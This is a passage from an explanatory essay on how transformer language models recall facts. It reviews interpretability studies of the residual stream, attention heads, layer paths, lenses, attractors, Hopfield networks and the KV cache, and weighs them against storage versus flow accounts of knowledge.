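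2. The feed-forward layers from 2 to 6 transform the sum into a vector that represents the sport.
3. A head in layer 16 reads the sport there and passes it to the final position.

The Google DeepMind team combined that head's weights with the output matrix to get a fixed linear test for the three sports. The test gave the right sport for 98% of the athletes at layer 16, and for about 90% as early as layer 6. With the other simplifications also in place, accuracy at layer 6 was still 85%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The text before the name made little difference, since accuracy was only slightly lower when the prompt contained just a start-of-text marker and the athlete's name.

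In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, and took the vector at the last token, "Wales", from one layer at a time. They substituted each vector for the final name in a different prompt, which listed names with short descriptions. The model then wrote a description of whatever the vector represented.

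| Layer | Description the model wrote, in brief | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title of reigning queens and queens consort | A princess or queen, no one in particular |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Any Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles | Diana |

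The vector first represents the word at its own position, then adds information from more distant words in later layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found a similar trend across 400 names. On average, the descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over the first five layers, and they were much better for popular names than for rare ones.

The readout shows that, at least with this prompt, layer 6 provides enough to pick out Diana and layer 3 does not. It doesn't show that the vector at layer 6 contains her dates. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the inserted vector still passes through the remaining layers, which can add information of their own. The vector may only identify Diana well enough for later layers to supply the dates.

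### The search for the fact in single neurons

The DeepMind researchers had narrowed recall of an athlete's sport down to five feed-forward layers, and they hoped to explain those layers in terms of individual neurons, the intermediate numbers inside each layer. They say they mostly failed, but the explanations they ruled out are informative.

The simplest was that single neurons recognise full names. Let M be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let J do the same for the surname Jordan. A neuron that computes

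ReLU(M + J − 1)

outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. Many such neurons, each responding to several athletes, could together write every known fact about each of them in one step. The Google DeepMind team tested three consequences of this idea.

Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model noticeably worse, especially the connections from layer 2. This is evidence against that explanation, which requires the layers to work independently of one another.

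The neurons that write the sport should also be the ones that recognise the name. To measure recognition, the team took a neuron's response to Michael Jordan, subtracted its average responses to other Michaels and to other Jordans, and added its average response to people with neither name. For the neuron above, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the total effect came from neurons that both recognised the name and wrote directly to the head that reads the sport, and the rest depended on intermediate steps.

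Finally, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan that the model can complete. The team found nine such facts, disabled neurons one at a time, and compared how much this impaired the model on each fact. The correlations between facts were very low. Only the year the NBA drafted him and the year he played at the Olympics were even moderately correlated, perhaps because both answers are years.

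Another explanation was that early layers convert each name into an arbitrary code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer look alike, and later layers look up the code. In its pure form, this predicts that nobody could read the sport from the stream until the lookup begins. But a linear classifier trained on the combined name tokens was already right about half the time, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger jump at layer 5. A neuron in that layer responds more strongly to baseball players and helps the model name their sport. It also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links" headings, so it wasn't dedicated to baseball.

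These results count against the idea that the model stores a single record for each person and can read any fact from it. They fit better with separate storage for separate facts, because disabling the neurons that matter most for Jordan's sport does not do the most damage to the model's recall of his other facts. But the test covered only facts about Jordan, and those neurons may be just as important for thousands of other players. The failure to find a readable mechanism does not favour the flow account either, because names and sports are largely arbitrary pairs, and a network that memorised them would have few meaningful intermediate steps to find.

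### Partial answers that add up

If the vector at "Jordan" contains his sport, his team and his country, something has to select the sport. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined this stage, again mostly in Pythia 2.8B. They calculated how much each head added to the score of each possible answer, and divided that contribution according to the position it came from. They found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

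- Subject heads read the name and promote facts about that person.
- Relation heads read words such as "plays the sport of" and promote many sports, with little regard to who the person is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers, like relation heads, promote many answers of the right type.

Subject heads promote attributes of the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". The model gets the right answer because the contributions from subject heads and relation heads overlap on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt asks for Jordan's sport. Subject heads add 3 points each to "basketball", "NBA" and "Chicago", and relation heads add 3 points each to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Either group alone would leave "basketball" tied with two other tokens. Together they give it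 6 points against 3 for each rival, and if these five tokens were the only candidates, its probability would be 83%.

The additive account partly supports both sides of the dispute. The subject heads bring up facts about Jordan whether or not the prompt requires them, as one would expect if the facts are stored. But no single component need supply "basketball" as the answer to this question, because the answer emerges from the sum of the components' contributions during the run. The evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct if the answer was anywhere in its top ten tokens. They also saw early signs that the output of relation heads depends more on the person in larger models.

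Not all transformers divide the work as GPT-2 does. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed the connections between components of a medium-sized GPT-2 that it didn't need to recall a fact. Less than 10% of the network's connections preserved over 70% of its performance on the facts used to select them, but these connections involved heads and feed-forward layers at many depths. In TinyLLaMA, a small model with the LLaMA design, the important components were more concentrated. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward layers play a key part in GPT-style models, whereas in models based on Alibaba's Qwen the associations lie more in attention.

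### One matrix for a whole relation

The head that reads sports in Pythia applies the same matrix to every athlete. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how many relations work like this. Their main model was GPT-J, with further tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B. Let s be the vector at the last token of a name in a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

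o ≈ βWs + b

The constant β corrects a tendency to underestimate the size of the change. To get W, they calculated how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, then averaged the results over eight examples, without training on answers. If the approximation holds, a matrix calculated from eight musicians should also give the right instrument for other musicians.

They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the formula matched the first token of the model's answer for most names. Zewe (2024) reports a success rate of more than 60% in the MIT News article *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism*, but the formula reached that rate for only about half of the relations.

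A formula could match the model's answers without describing anything the model does. Hernandez and colleagues therefore ran it in reverse. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they calculated the change to his vector that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In this equation, o′ is the final vector for a guitarist. In practice, they used an approximate inverse because the exact one was unstable. For several relations, adding Δs switched the answer about as reliably as replacing the whole vector with the guitarist's. The model evidently uses the information the formula picks out.

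The formula failed on other relations that look just as simple. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced its answer more than 6% of the time. Results were worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest these relations may have too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly, so the model uses a more complicated procedure, possibly across several layers.

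People's names also seem harder to learn. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested snapshots of the open model OLMo-7B from different points in its training. The model first reached 80% accuracy on questions whose answers are mostly places after about 104 billion tokens of training text. It took about 293 billion for questions whose answers are the names of people, such as chief executives and film directors. They offer a similar explanation, that the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

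The company's vector may still contain the chief executive's name in a form that a linear formula can't read. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted GPT-J's vectors for company names into a prompt asking for the chief executive, the model produced the right name 47.8% of the time, against 5% for a linear classifier. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because a classifier can choose only among answers from its training examples, a severe handicap when nearly every company has a different chief executive. And as with Diana, the layers above the insertion point may have retrieved the name rather than reading it from the vector.

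The relations that do work support part of the storage account. The matrix for "plays the sport of" is the same for every athlete, so by the middle layers Jordan's vector must already contain something that distinguishes basketball players from tennis players. This doesn't show how the earlier layers put it there.

### How many layers one fact needs

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. They tested Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B (36 layers), with 2,000 prompts for each model. Each model answered all of its prompts correctly, in a single token. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the answer was "German".

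The first step was to find the layer after which the name needs no more processing. An intervention called "lock" takes the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and copies them, unchanged, into all higher layers at the same positions. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. The lowest layer at which the vectors can be locked and the model still answers "German" is called the sufficient layer.

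Some layers below that point may not matter, so a second intervention, "isolate", tests smaller sets of layers. It uses activations from a matching prompt about someone else, here Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Suppose the set is layers 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's starting embeddings directly, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. At the other layers up to 8, the name's positions contain the activations for Gates. If the model still says "German", those other layers were not needed for the answer.

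The search for a set, which the researchers call a path, is greedy. From the embeddings, it makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then makes the longest possible jump from there, and so on until it reaches a sufficient vector. In the researchers' illustration with Merkel, a jump from the embeddings to layer 5 produces "English", but a jump to layer 4 works, and the next one goes to layer 8. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the original sufficient layer, to see whether the model could also compute the fact later. These are the averages:

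| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Path length, counting the embeddings as one step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Sufficient layer on the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The name is ready within the first quarter of either network, but almost never after a single layer. The paths are less scattered than the paper's title suggests, at least in LLaMA, where two thirds of them use every layer up to the sufficient one. In about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative still gave the right answer, so different sequences of layers can have much the same effect.

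The vector at the end of the path is necessary but often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues replaced it and everything above it with activations for the other person, the model lost the answer more than 99% of the time. But when they kept this vector in all the higher layers and replaced only the layers below, the model still failed on 44.5% of prompts in LLaMA and 56.05% in Qwen. One explanation is that heads at later positions also read the name in lower layers, where the activations now came from Gates instead of Merkel. They also found that in about half of LLaMA's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the name directly to later positions, which supports this explanation. The final position therefore does more than copy a completed entry.

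The model forms a recognisable representation of the person in the Diana example, but it does not always do so on the way to a fact. Hochman and colleagues applied the same readout along their paths and recovered the full name in only 12.9% of LLaMA's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The readout may have missed some cases, but a model can evidently supply a fact about someone without passing through a state where this readout can recover the name.

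All this is strong evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one layer and can be fetched in one step, because one layer would then usually be enough. But a layer can be necessary without storing the fact. In Pythia, two layers mainly combined the parts of the name before the lookup began, and other layers may convert a fact into a form that heads can read. A path of five layers could therefore include one that stores the association between Merkel and German and four that prepare the name or convert the fact. Lock and isolate change activations, not weights, so they can't distinguish this case from one in which the fact is spread evenly over all five layers.

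The alternative paths also don't show that nothing is stored. If a model can reach "German" by two routes, it may have stored the fact twice, or it may reach the same weights in two ways. Hochman and colleagues conclude that knowledge is stored across several layers, and they suggest this may explain why the best place to edit a fact often differs from where other methods locate it. Supporting the flow account would require showing that the weights contain no separable item for Merkel's language, and only experiments that change the weights can test that.

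Word order complicates comparing these paths with the Jordan prompt. Most of the 2,000 prompts put the relation before the name, so the layers at "Merkel" could already use the words "mother tongue". The researchers saw no clear effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the name first.

The main paths are better established than the alternatives. The researchers used a greedy search, which doesn't try every combination of layers, and only two end points, so they regard their count of alternatives as a minimum. To check whether feeding in activations for another person had distorted the results, they gave the skipped layers the latest vector from the path instead. The main paths barely changed, but the alternatives ended about three or four layers later.

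More importantly, Hochman and colleagues don't know whether a model uses the alternative paths in normal runs. The paths may be leftovers from training that work only when someone intervenes. Hakimi and colleagues give some reason to take this possibility seriously. In OLMo-7B, the set of heads that contributed only to particular answers changed greatly during training. Of all the heads that had this role either at 838 billion tokens or in the finished model, only about 20% had it at both points.

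## The residual stream as a trajectory through the layers

The experiments on names examine what individual layers add to the residual stream, while some researchers study the same vectors as the path of a moving point. In the Jordan prompt, the layers of GPT-2 small move the point at "of" from a position unrelated to Jordan to one that the output matrix converts into "basketball". This gives the flow account a technical form, which *Memory Isn't Real* does not attempt. If the path is smooth and every layer bends it only slightly, there is no particular moment in the forward pass when the model retrieves the fact.

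### Layers as steps in time

A differential equation states how fast a quantity changes, given its present value. Euler's method, the simplest way to solve one on a computer, divides time into short steps of length h and treats the rate of change g as constant within each step:

x(t + h) = x(t) + h × g(x(t), t)

A transformer layer computes x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)), where f is the combined output of its attention and feed-forward parts. Attention also draws on earlier positions. The formula has the same form as a step of Euler's method for solving a differential equation, with f as the change over one step and the layer number as time.

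Suppose x starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its size, so that g = −x. At time 1, the exact value of x is 0.368. Euler's method gives 0.352 with 12 steps, 0.360 with 24 and 0.364 with 48, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error. If transformers worked this way, a model with 48 layers would follow almost the same path as one with 24, in steps half as long, and no single layer would matter much.

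A transformer's design does not guarantee that its layers approximate a differential equation. Euler's method applies the same rule at every step, but each transformer layer has its own weights, so layer 8 may do something unrelated to layer 7. A single layer can also move the stream a long way. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a mathematical bound on the gap between a residual network (one whose layers add to their input) and the corresponding differential equation. The bound shrinks to zero as the network gets deeper only if the layers' functions vary smoothly with depth. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) describes a case where they do. If all layers start training with identical weights, set so that they initially add nothing, the trained network still approximates a differential equation.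 Language models, however, normally start with different random weights in each layer.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested the analogy on actual language models. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned the stream's vector by nearly 90 degrees. The middle layers turned it much less and fairly evenly, by about 26 degrees each, for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models the turns were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. These results match what the differential equation predicts.

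However, the directions of the updates don't fit a smooth path. Short steps along a smooth path each point almost the same way as the one before, but neighbouring updates in the Pythia models pointed in largely unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues think that most middle layers instead make similar, noisy estimates of the same thing, whose errors partly cancel. If L layers make independent errors of equal size, the variance of their average falls as 1/L. Using about 200 data points from an earlier study of model sizes, they found that the part of the prediction error that depends on depth falls at about that rate (fitted exponent 1.2 ± 0.3).

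Smooth dynamics can produce a similar curve, so the researchers also trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When the large network's layers all had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent was near 1 early in training but rose to 3 as the small networks learned to follow the path. When its layers had unrelated weights, the exponent was about 1, as in the language models. The small networks had no attention, and the prediction error for language models is an average over many words, few of which require recalling a fact. The evidence against smoothness is therefore stronger than the evidence that models recall facts by averaging.

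### What a lens can show

To follow a prediction along the path, researchers need to translate the vector at each layer into words. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last. The tuned lens drops this assumption. It gives each layer its own matrix A and constant vector b:

tuned lens(x) = logit lens(Ax + b)

Researchers train A and b to make the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens can therefore find "basketball" even when it is represented in a direction that later layers have not yet converted into the output word's direction.

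Training creates a different problem, because the translator may learn to predict an answer from clues the model has not yet used. The Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip to the output when a model has to work through an unspoken step. The study therefore introduced a "Jacobian lens", which calculates how a small change in a layer's vector would change the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, this lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

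Even this lens captured at most 10% of the variation in the stream's activations. When the Anthropic researchers removed the ten strongest of the directions it reads at every position across a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as before on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, where it had to produce the answer itself, its score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. A model may therefore recognise a right answer using information that never appears in the lens's readout.

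### Adding vectors doesn't make the stream linear

The final vector is a plain sum, but that doesn't make each addition an independent contribution to the answer. In an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that researchers can conclude much less from the sum than they tend to assume.

Suppose the residual stream holds a single number, x, and one layer adds 3 × ReLU(x − 1) to it. When x is 1, the layer adds nothing and the result is 1. If x rises by 0.5, the layer adds 1.5 and the result is 3, an increase of 2. If x falls by 0.5, the layer still adds nothing, so the result falls by 0.5. The effect of a change isn't proportional to its size, even though the layer's output is always its input plus an addition. In a transformer, a vector inserted at one layer alters what every later layer adds.

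Hewitt points out that a network without a residual stream is "linear" in the same trivial sense, because its last vector is also a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the last layer and 0 for the rest. Only the final step, from the last vector to the scores, is reliably linear (after rescaling).

This limits what we can conclude from splitting the score for "basketball" in the Jordan prompt into twenty-five parts. The split correctly describes a finished run, but removing one part would change others, so it can't predict what the model would do without that part. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that a logit lens reading at layer 6 matches what the model would output at that point. Hewitt accepts that lenses and added vectors often work in practice, perhaps because residual connections make such functions easier to learn, but he wants experiments to establish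 this case by case.

### Early guesses and late refinement

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models and described a "guess-then-refine" pattern. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and "of", compared with about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early predictions.

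"Guess" may be too strong a word for the early readings. The tuned lens has a constant term, so it can return common words even from a vector that contains nothing useful. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens with the influence of the most common token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated, which makes a simple training bias a less likely explanation. But the readings may only mean that early vectors contain little information about the next word, not that the model first predicts "the" and later changes its prediction.

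Facts appeared fairly late. The right single-token answer first became a leading candidate at about layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. For three-token answers in Pythia, the averages were layer 27 for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. The depth at which part of an answer appears therefore depends on the preceding text as well as on the fact, since "York" is easy to predict after "New". Some of the delay probably also comes from moving information to the final position, because models can finish most of their processing of a name within the first quarter of their layers, well before the answer appears there.

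A patching experiment, which doesn't depend on the lens, shows a sharper change. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia a sentiment question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative". They then copied the vector at the answer position into a run on a multiple-choice question. In the early layers, this swap still left Pythia answering with a letter from A to D. When they made the swap after a transition in the middle layers, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The transition appears at about the same depth with the tuned lens. If the vector is replaced before that depth, later layers can evidently still rebuild the right kind of answer from the rest of the prompt.

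*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten school mathematics problems. Relative to the size of the stream, each layer's contribution dropped sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. From around the middle onward, the logit lens predictions also moved steadily closer to the model's final prediction.

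Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the other layers and barely affected predictions for later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping a first-half layer did. They conclude that the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities for the next word, with layers that depend little on one another. This fits the averaging that Liu and colleagues propose. It would also fit a smooth path in very short steps, where leaving out one step moves the point only slightly.

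To see what extra layers are for, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the residual stream of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a deeper 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. They also found no sign that harder problems used later layers. Gurnee and colleagues report a counterexample in Claude Opus 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, their lens showed 21 at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. A model can therefore work through a problem step by step across its layers, even if the average over many problems doesn't show it.

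### Continuity, acceleration and recovery

*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) is the most direct attempt to study the stream as a moving point, using methods borrowed from neuroscience. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the stream in Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages. They took the vector before the attention step and before the feed-forward step in each of the 32 layers, which gives 64 points along the path. They call each of the vector's 4,096 numbers a unit.

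The correlation between a unit's value at one point and its value at the next was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose in later ones. Fernando and Guitchounts find this surprising because nothing in the design gives individual units a fixed meaning. But additive updates produce such correlations almost automatically. If a layer adds something unrelated to a unit's current value, with half the standard deviation, the correlation is still 1/√1.25, or 0.89. High correlations show that the additions are small compared with the stream, and they would appear whether or not the additions came from stored facts.

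They measured speed as the length of the difference between successive vectors. It was roughly constant in the early layers and increased later, most steeply in the last third of the network. Csordás and colleagues found smaller contributions in the second half, but they divided each contribution by the length of the stream, which also grows. For example, a step of length 3 is 30% of a vector of length 10, while a step of length 6 is only 15% of a vector of length 40. Each part of a layer works on a rescaled copy of the stream, so relative size is usually the better guide to how much a step matters, and by that measure the stream mostly slows down.

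When they plotted each unit's value against its rate of change, the points traced an average of 10.74 loops over the 64 steps, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They liken the loops to unstable periodic orbits, which are paths that a system circles without settling into. We should expect some looping from any value that goes up and down, because it rises while its rate of change is positive and falls while the rate is negative.

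Their main test concerned attractors, which are states or paths that a system returns to after a disturbance. They reduced the recorded vectors to the two dimensions with the most variation and laid a grid over this plane, typically ten points by ten. While the model processed the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", they replaced its activations with the vector for one of these points and followed the stream over the next twelve steps. They repeated this at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31.

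The stream recovered best from disturbances at layers 7, 15 and 23, staying closer to its undisturbed path. After a disturbance at layer 0 it often ended up far from that path, and a disturbance at layer 31 had an even larger effect. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model may correct its own errors, though they cautiously call the behaviour "attractor-like".

The evidence is thin. The paper gives no figure for how often or how closely the stream returned, and its abstract attributes the effect to the lower layers although its results favour the middle ones. After a disturbance at layer 31, the stream has almost no layers left in which to recover, so its failure to do so is not very informative. The replacement vectors also keep only two of 4,096 dimensions of variation and may be unlike anything the model normally produces. Most importantly for the dispute, the stream partly returned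 to its ordinary path for a line of film dialogue, so the test does not show an attractor for any particular fact.

### Regions with sharp borders

Better evidence for something like attractors comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, who tested Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the stream after the first layer, at the last token, for two prompts A and B, and moved from one to the other in small steps:

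x = A + α(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1

The researchers let the remaining layers run at each of 50 values of α and measured how far the final vector had moved. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". The output for this pair hardly changed at first, jumped around the middle, and then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two that ended in a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the smallest Qwen2 model's output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests that both prompts lay in one region.

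Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the borders were sharper in larger models and after longer training. Untrained networks showed almost a straight line, so training produces the effect. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

Gurnee and colleagues did a related experiment with meanings. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the stream reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, the stream was close to what one of the two countries would have produced alone, and it switched between them at a sharp threshold as the proportions changed.

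A process can snap to one of several outcomes without a stored list of them, so this behavior doesn't establish that the model retrieves one of two stored countries. For example, a rule that rounds to the nearest whole number turns 2.4 into 2 and 2.6 into 3, and it works equally well for numbers that nobody has given it before. Neither experiment checked whether the model also settles on facts about the country in this way.

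### Retrieval that is also a flow

The physicist John Hopfield described a network in 1982 in which retrieving a memory means letting the state move until it stops. Its units are all connected to one another, and each has the value +1 or −1. To store the pattern p = (1,1,−1,−1), set the weights to

W = ppᵀ − I

This is the rule that linked the sight of a rose to its smell, except that it links a pattern to itself and (because of the −I) gives no unit a connection to itself. Written out, the weights are:

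| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 | From unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| To unit 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| To unit 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| To unit 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the network starts at (1,1,−1,1), only the last unit is wrong. Multiplying by W gives (1,1,−1,−3), and keeping only the signs gives (1,1,−1,−1). The network recovers the stored pattern in one update, and a second update leaves it unchanged.

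The same update can be written as an addition to the current state x, in the form used by a transformer layer:

x + f(x), where f(x) = sign(Wx) − x

Here f(x) is (0,0,0,−2). If each step adds only a quarter of f(x), the last unit goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.125, then to −0.156, and reaches −0.94 after twelve steps. Anyone who read the state after each step would see the answer form gradually, with no single moment of retrieval. Yet the pattern was in the weights from the start, and deleting it would prevent the recovery.

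The network can also settle on a pattern that nobody stored. The start at (−1,−1,1,−1) leads to (−1,−1,1,1), the opposite of p, so the existence of an attractor doesn't prove that someone stored it. Storing a second pattern can also break recovery. If we add the matrix for (1,−1,1,−1) to W, the network still stays in either stored pattern once it is there, but the start at (1,1,−1,1) no longer leads to p. Instead, the state alternates between two wrong answers. Subtracting the second matrix makes that start lead to p again.

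A transformer differs because it has new weights at every layer and runs for a fixed number of steps, so it may not reach a stable state. The example shows only that a process can be both retrieval from storage and movement along a path.

### Which observations separate the accounts

For that reason, most measurements of the path can't decide between storage and flow.

| Observation | Storage account | Flow account |
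|---|---|---|
| Predictions improve over many layers | Fits retrieval in small steps or from several layers, but not a single fetch | Fits |
| Units change little from step to step | Fits | Fits |
| Neighbouring layers push in unrelated directions | Fits, since separate layers can add separate items | Counts against a smooth path, but not against tendencies in general |
| The stream snaps to one of two readings | Fits the retrieval of one stored item | Fits a learned boundary, but not a gradual blend |

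The observations rule out the simplest versions of both the retrieval and generation accounts. A model that fetched every answer in one step would not refine its prediction over so many layers, and a residual stream that followed a smooth differential equation would not keep changing direction. But both results concern when changes happen across the layers, so they don't establish whether stored knowledge can be separated from the computation that uses it.

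A test of attractors could address separability if it focused on one fact. Researchers would slightly disturb the stream at "Jordan" in many directions and check whether it still led to "basketball". They would then change the weights and check whether this recovery disappeared while the streams for other athletes still led to the right sports. In the Hopfield network, subtracting one matrix removes the recovery of one pattern and preserves the others if the patterns are different enough.

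## What is computed from the context while text is being generated

The Jordan prompt needs only one new token, so the changes in its vectors from layer to layer matter most. In a longer text, the network can also reuse what it computed at earlier positions. These longer cases are the best examples for the flow account, because some of what a model computes in them depends on a text that did not exist when training ended.

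### What a new token can reach

Attention heads give each new token access to only some of the results computed at earlier positions. A head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small compares its query with keys from earlier positions. Layer 8 computes these keys, and the matching values, from the residual stream as it enters the layer, so only heads in layer 9 and above can use what layer 8 adds at those positions.

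Suppose layer 5 adds "plays basketball" to the vector at "Jordan". Attention heads at the later token "of" can copy this feature only from layer 6 onward. If the last layer added the feature, no later position could copy it, because no attention step remains.

When a model generates text word by word, the early layers at a new position can't use results from the late layers at earlier positions, even though all twelve layers have already run there. The blogger nostalgebraist explains why in *information flow in transformers*. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can process every position at once, one layer at a time. If an early layer depended on a late layer's result at an earlier position, the hardware would have to finish the earlier position before starting the later one. Generation follows the same rule so that the network performs the same computation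 it learned in training.

A chain of computation inside the network can therefore only move from lower layers to higher ones, and in GPT-2 small it passes through at most twelve layers, however long the text is. Results from higher layers can reach lower layers only through the token that the loop picks, whose embedding becomes the starting vector at the next position. A choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits, but it lets the network continue the computation through another twelve layers, which is one reason why written reasoning can help a model.

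Attention carries far more than that. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 separate connections, because 8 heads in each of 80 layers read from 100 earlier positions. Each connection carries 128 numbers. They use the figure to argue against the view that only the written transcript links one forward pass to the next. But the figure measures how much data moves between positions, and the network can recompute all of that data from the transcript.

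### Rebuilding the cache

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, argue that the KV cache is entirely redundant. Write h(l,p) for the rescaled stream vector at position p as it enters layer l. Then

key(l,p) = R(p) W_k(l) h(l,p)

value(l,p) = W_v(l) h(l,p)

Here W_k and W_v are weight matrices, and R(p) is a rotation that many current models use to mark the position. Everything on the right except h is fixed, so anyone who has the stream vectors can recompute the keys and values.

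Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. In layers with ordinary attention, the rebuilt keys and values matched the cached ones bit for bit. Each model also generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache, although it took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without one. In another test, they ran two small models on a question about the language of France and replaced the stream vectors at one layer with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The output became "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australian run, whichever layer they chose. The architecture guarantees this result, since the later layers compute only from those vectors.

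The paper proposes saving memory by keeping one stream vector per token, which takes 5 KB in Gemma 3 4B, instead of the cache, which takes 136 KB per token. But the formulas use each layer's own vector, and keeping all 34 of those would take 170 KB, more than the cache itself. If the software keeps only the vector from the bottom of the network, it has to run the layers again to get the others. That bottom vector is the token's embedding, so it contains no more information than the token does. The cache can therefore be recomputed from the text and the weights alone, which makes it more redundant than the paper's title suggests.

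A further practical limit is that the simple method of recomputing without a cache doesn't handle positions correctly in 29 of Gemma's 34 layers, where attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. With this method, Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing.

The cache is redundant, but the model still depends on it at every step. Qasim and colleagues also tested five methods that save memory by discarding part of the cache without recomputing it, and at most 28% of the tokens then matched the normal output. Matching queries against keys looks very much like retrieval. The cache can fairly be called storage in the sense that scratch paper stores the intermediate results of a sum, but neither the cache nor the stream is a separate source of the facts that the storage account describes.

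Everything in the cache follows from the text and the weights, but that doesn't mean it was already stored in either of them. The product of two long numbers follows from the numbers, but someone still has to multiply them. Cases where the network does this kind of computation best support the flow account.

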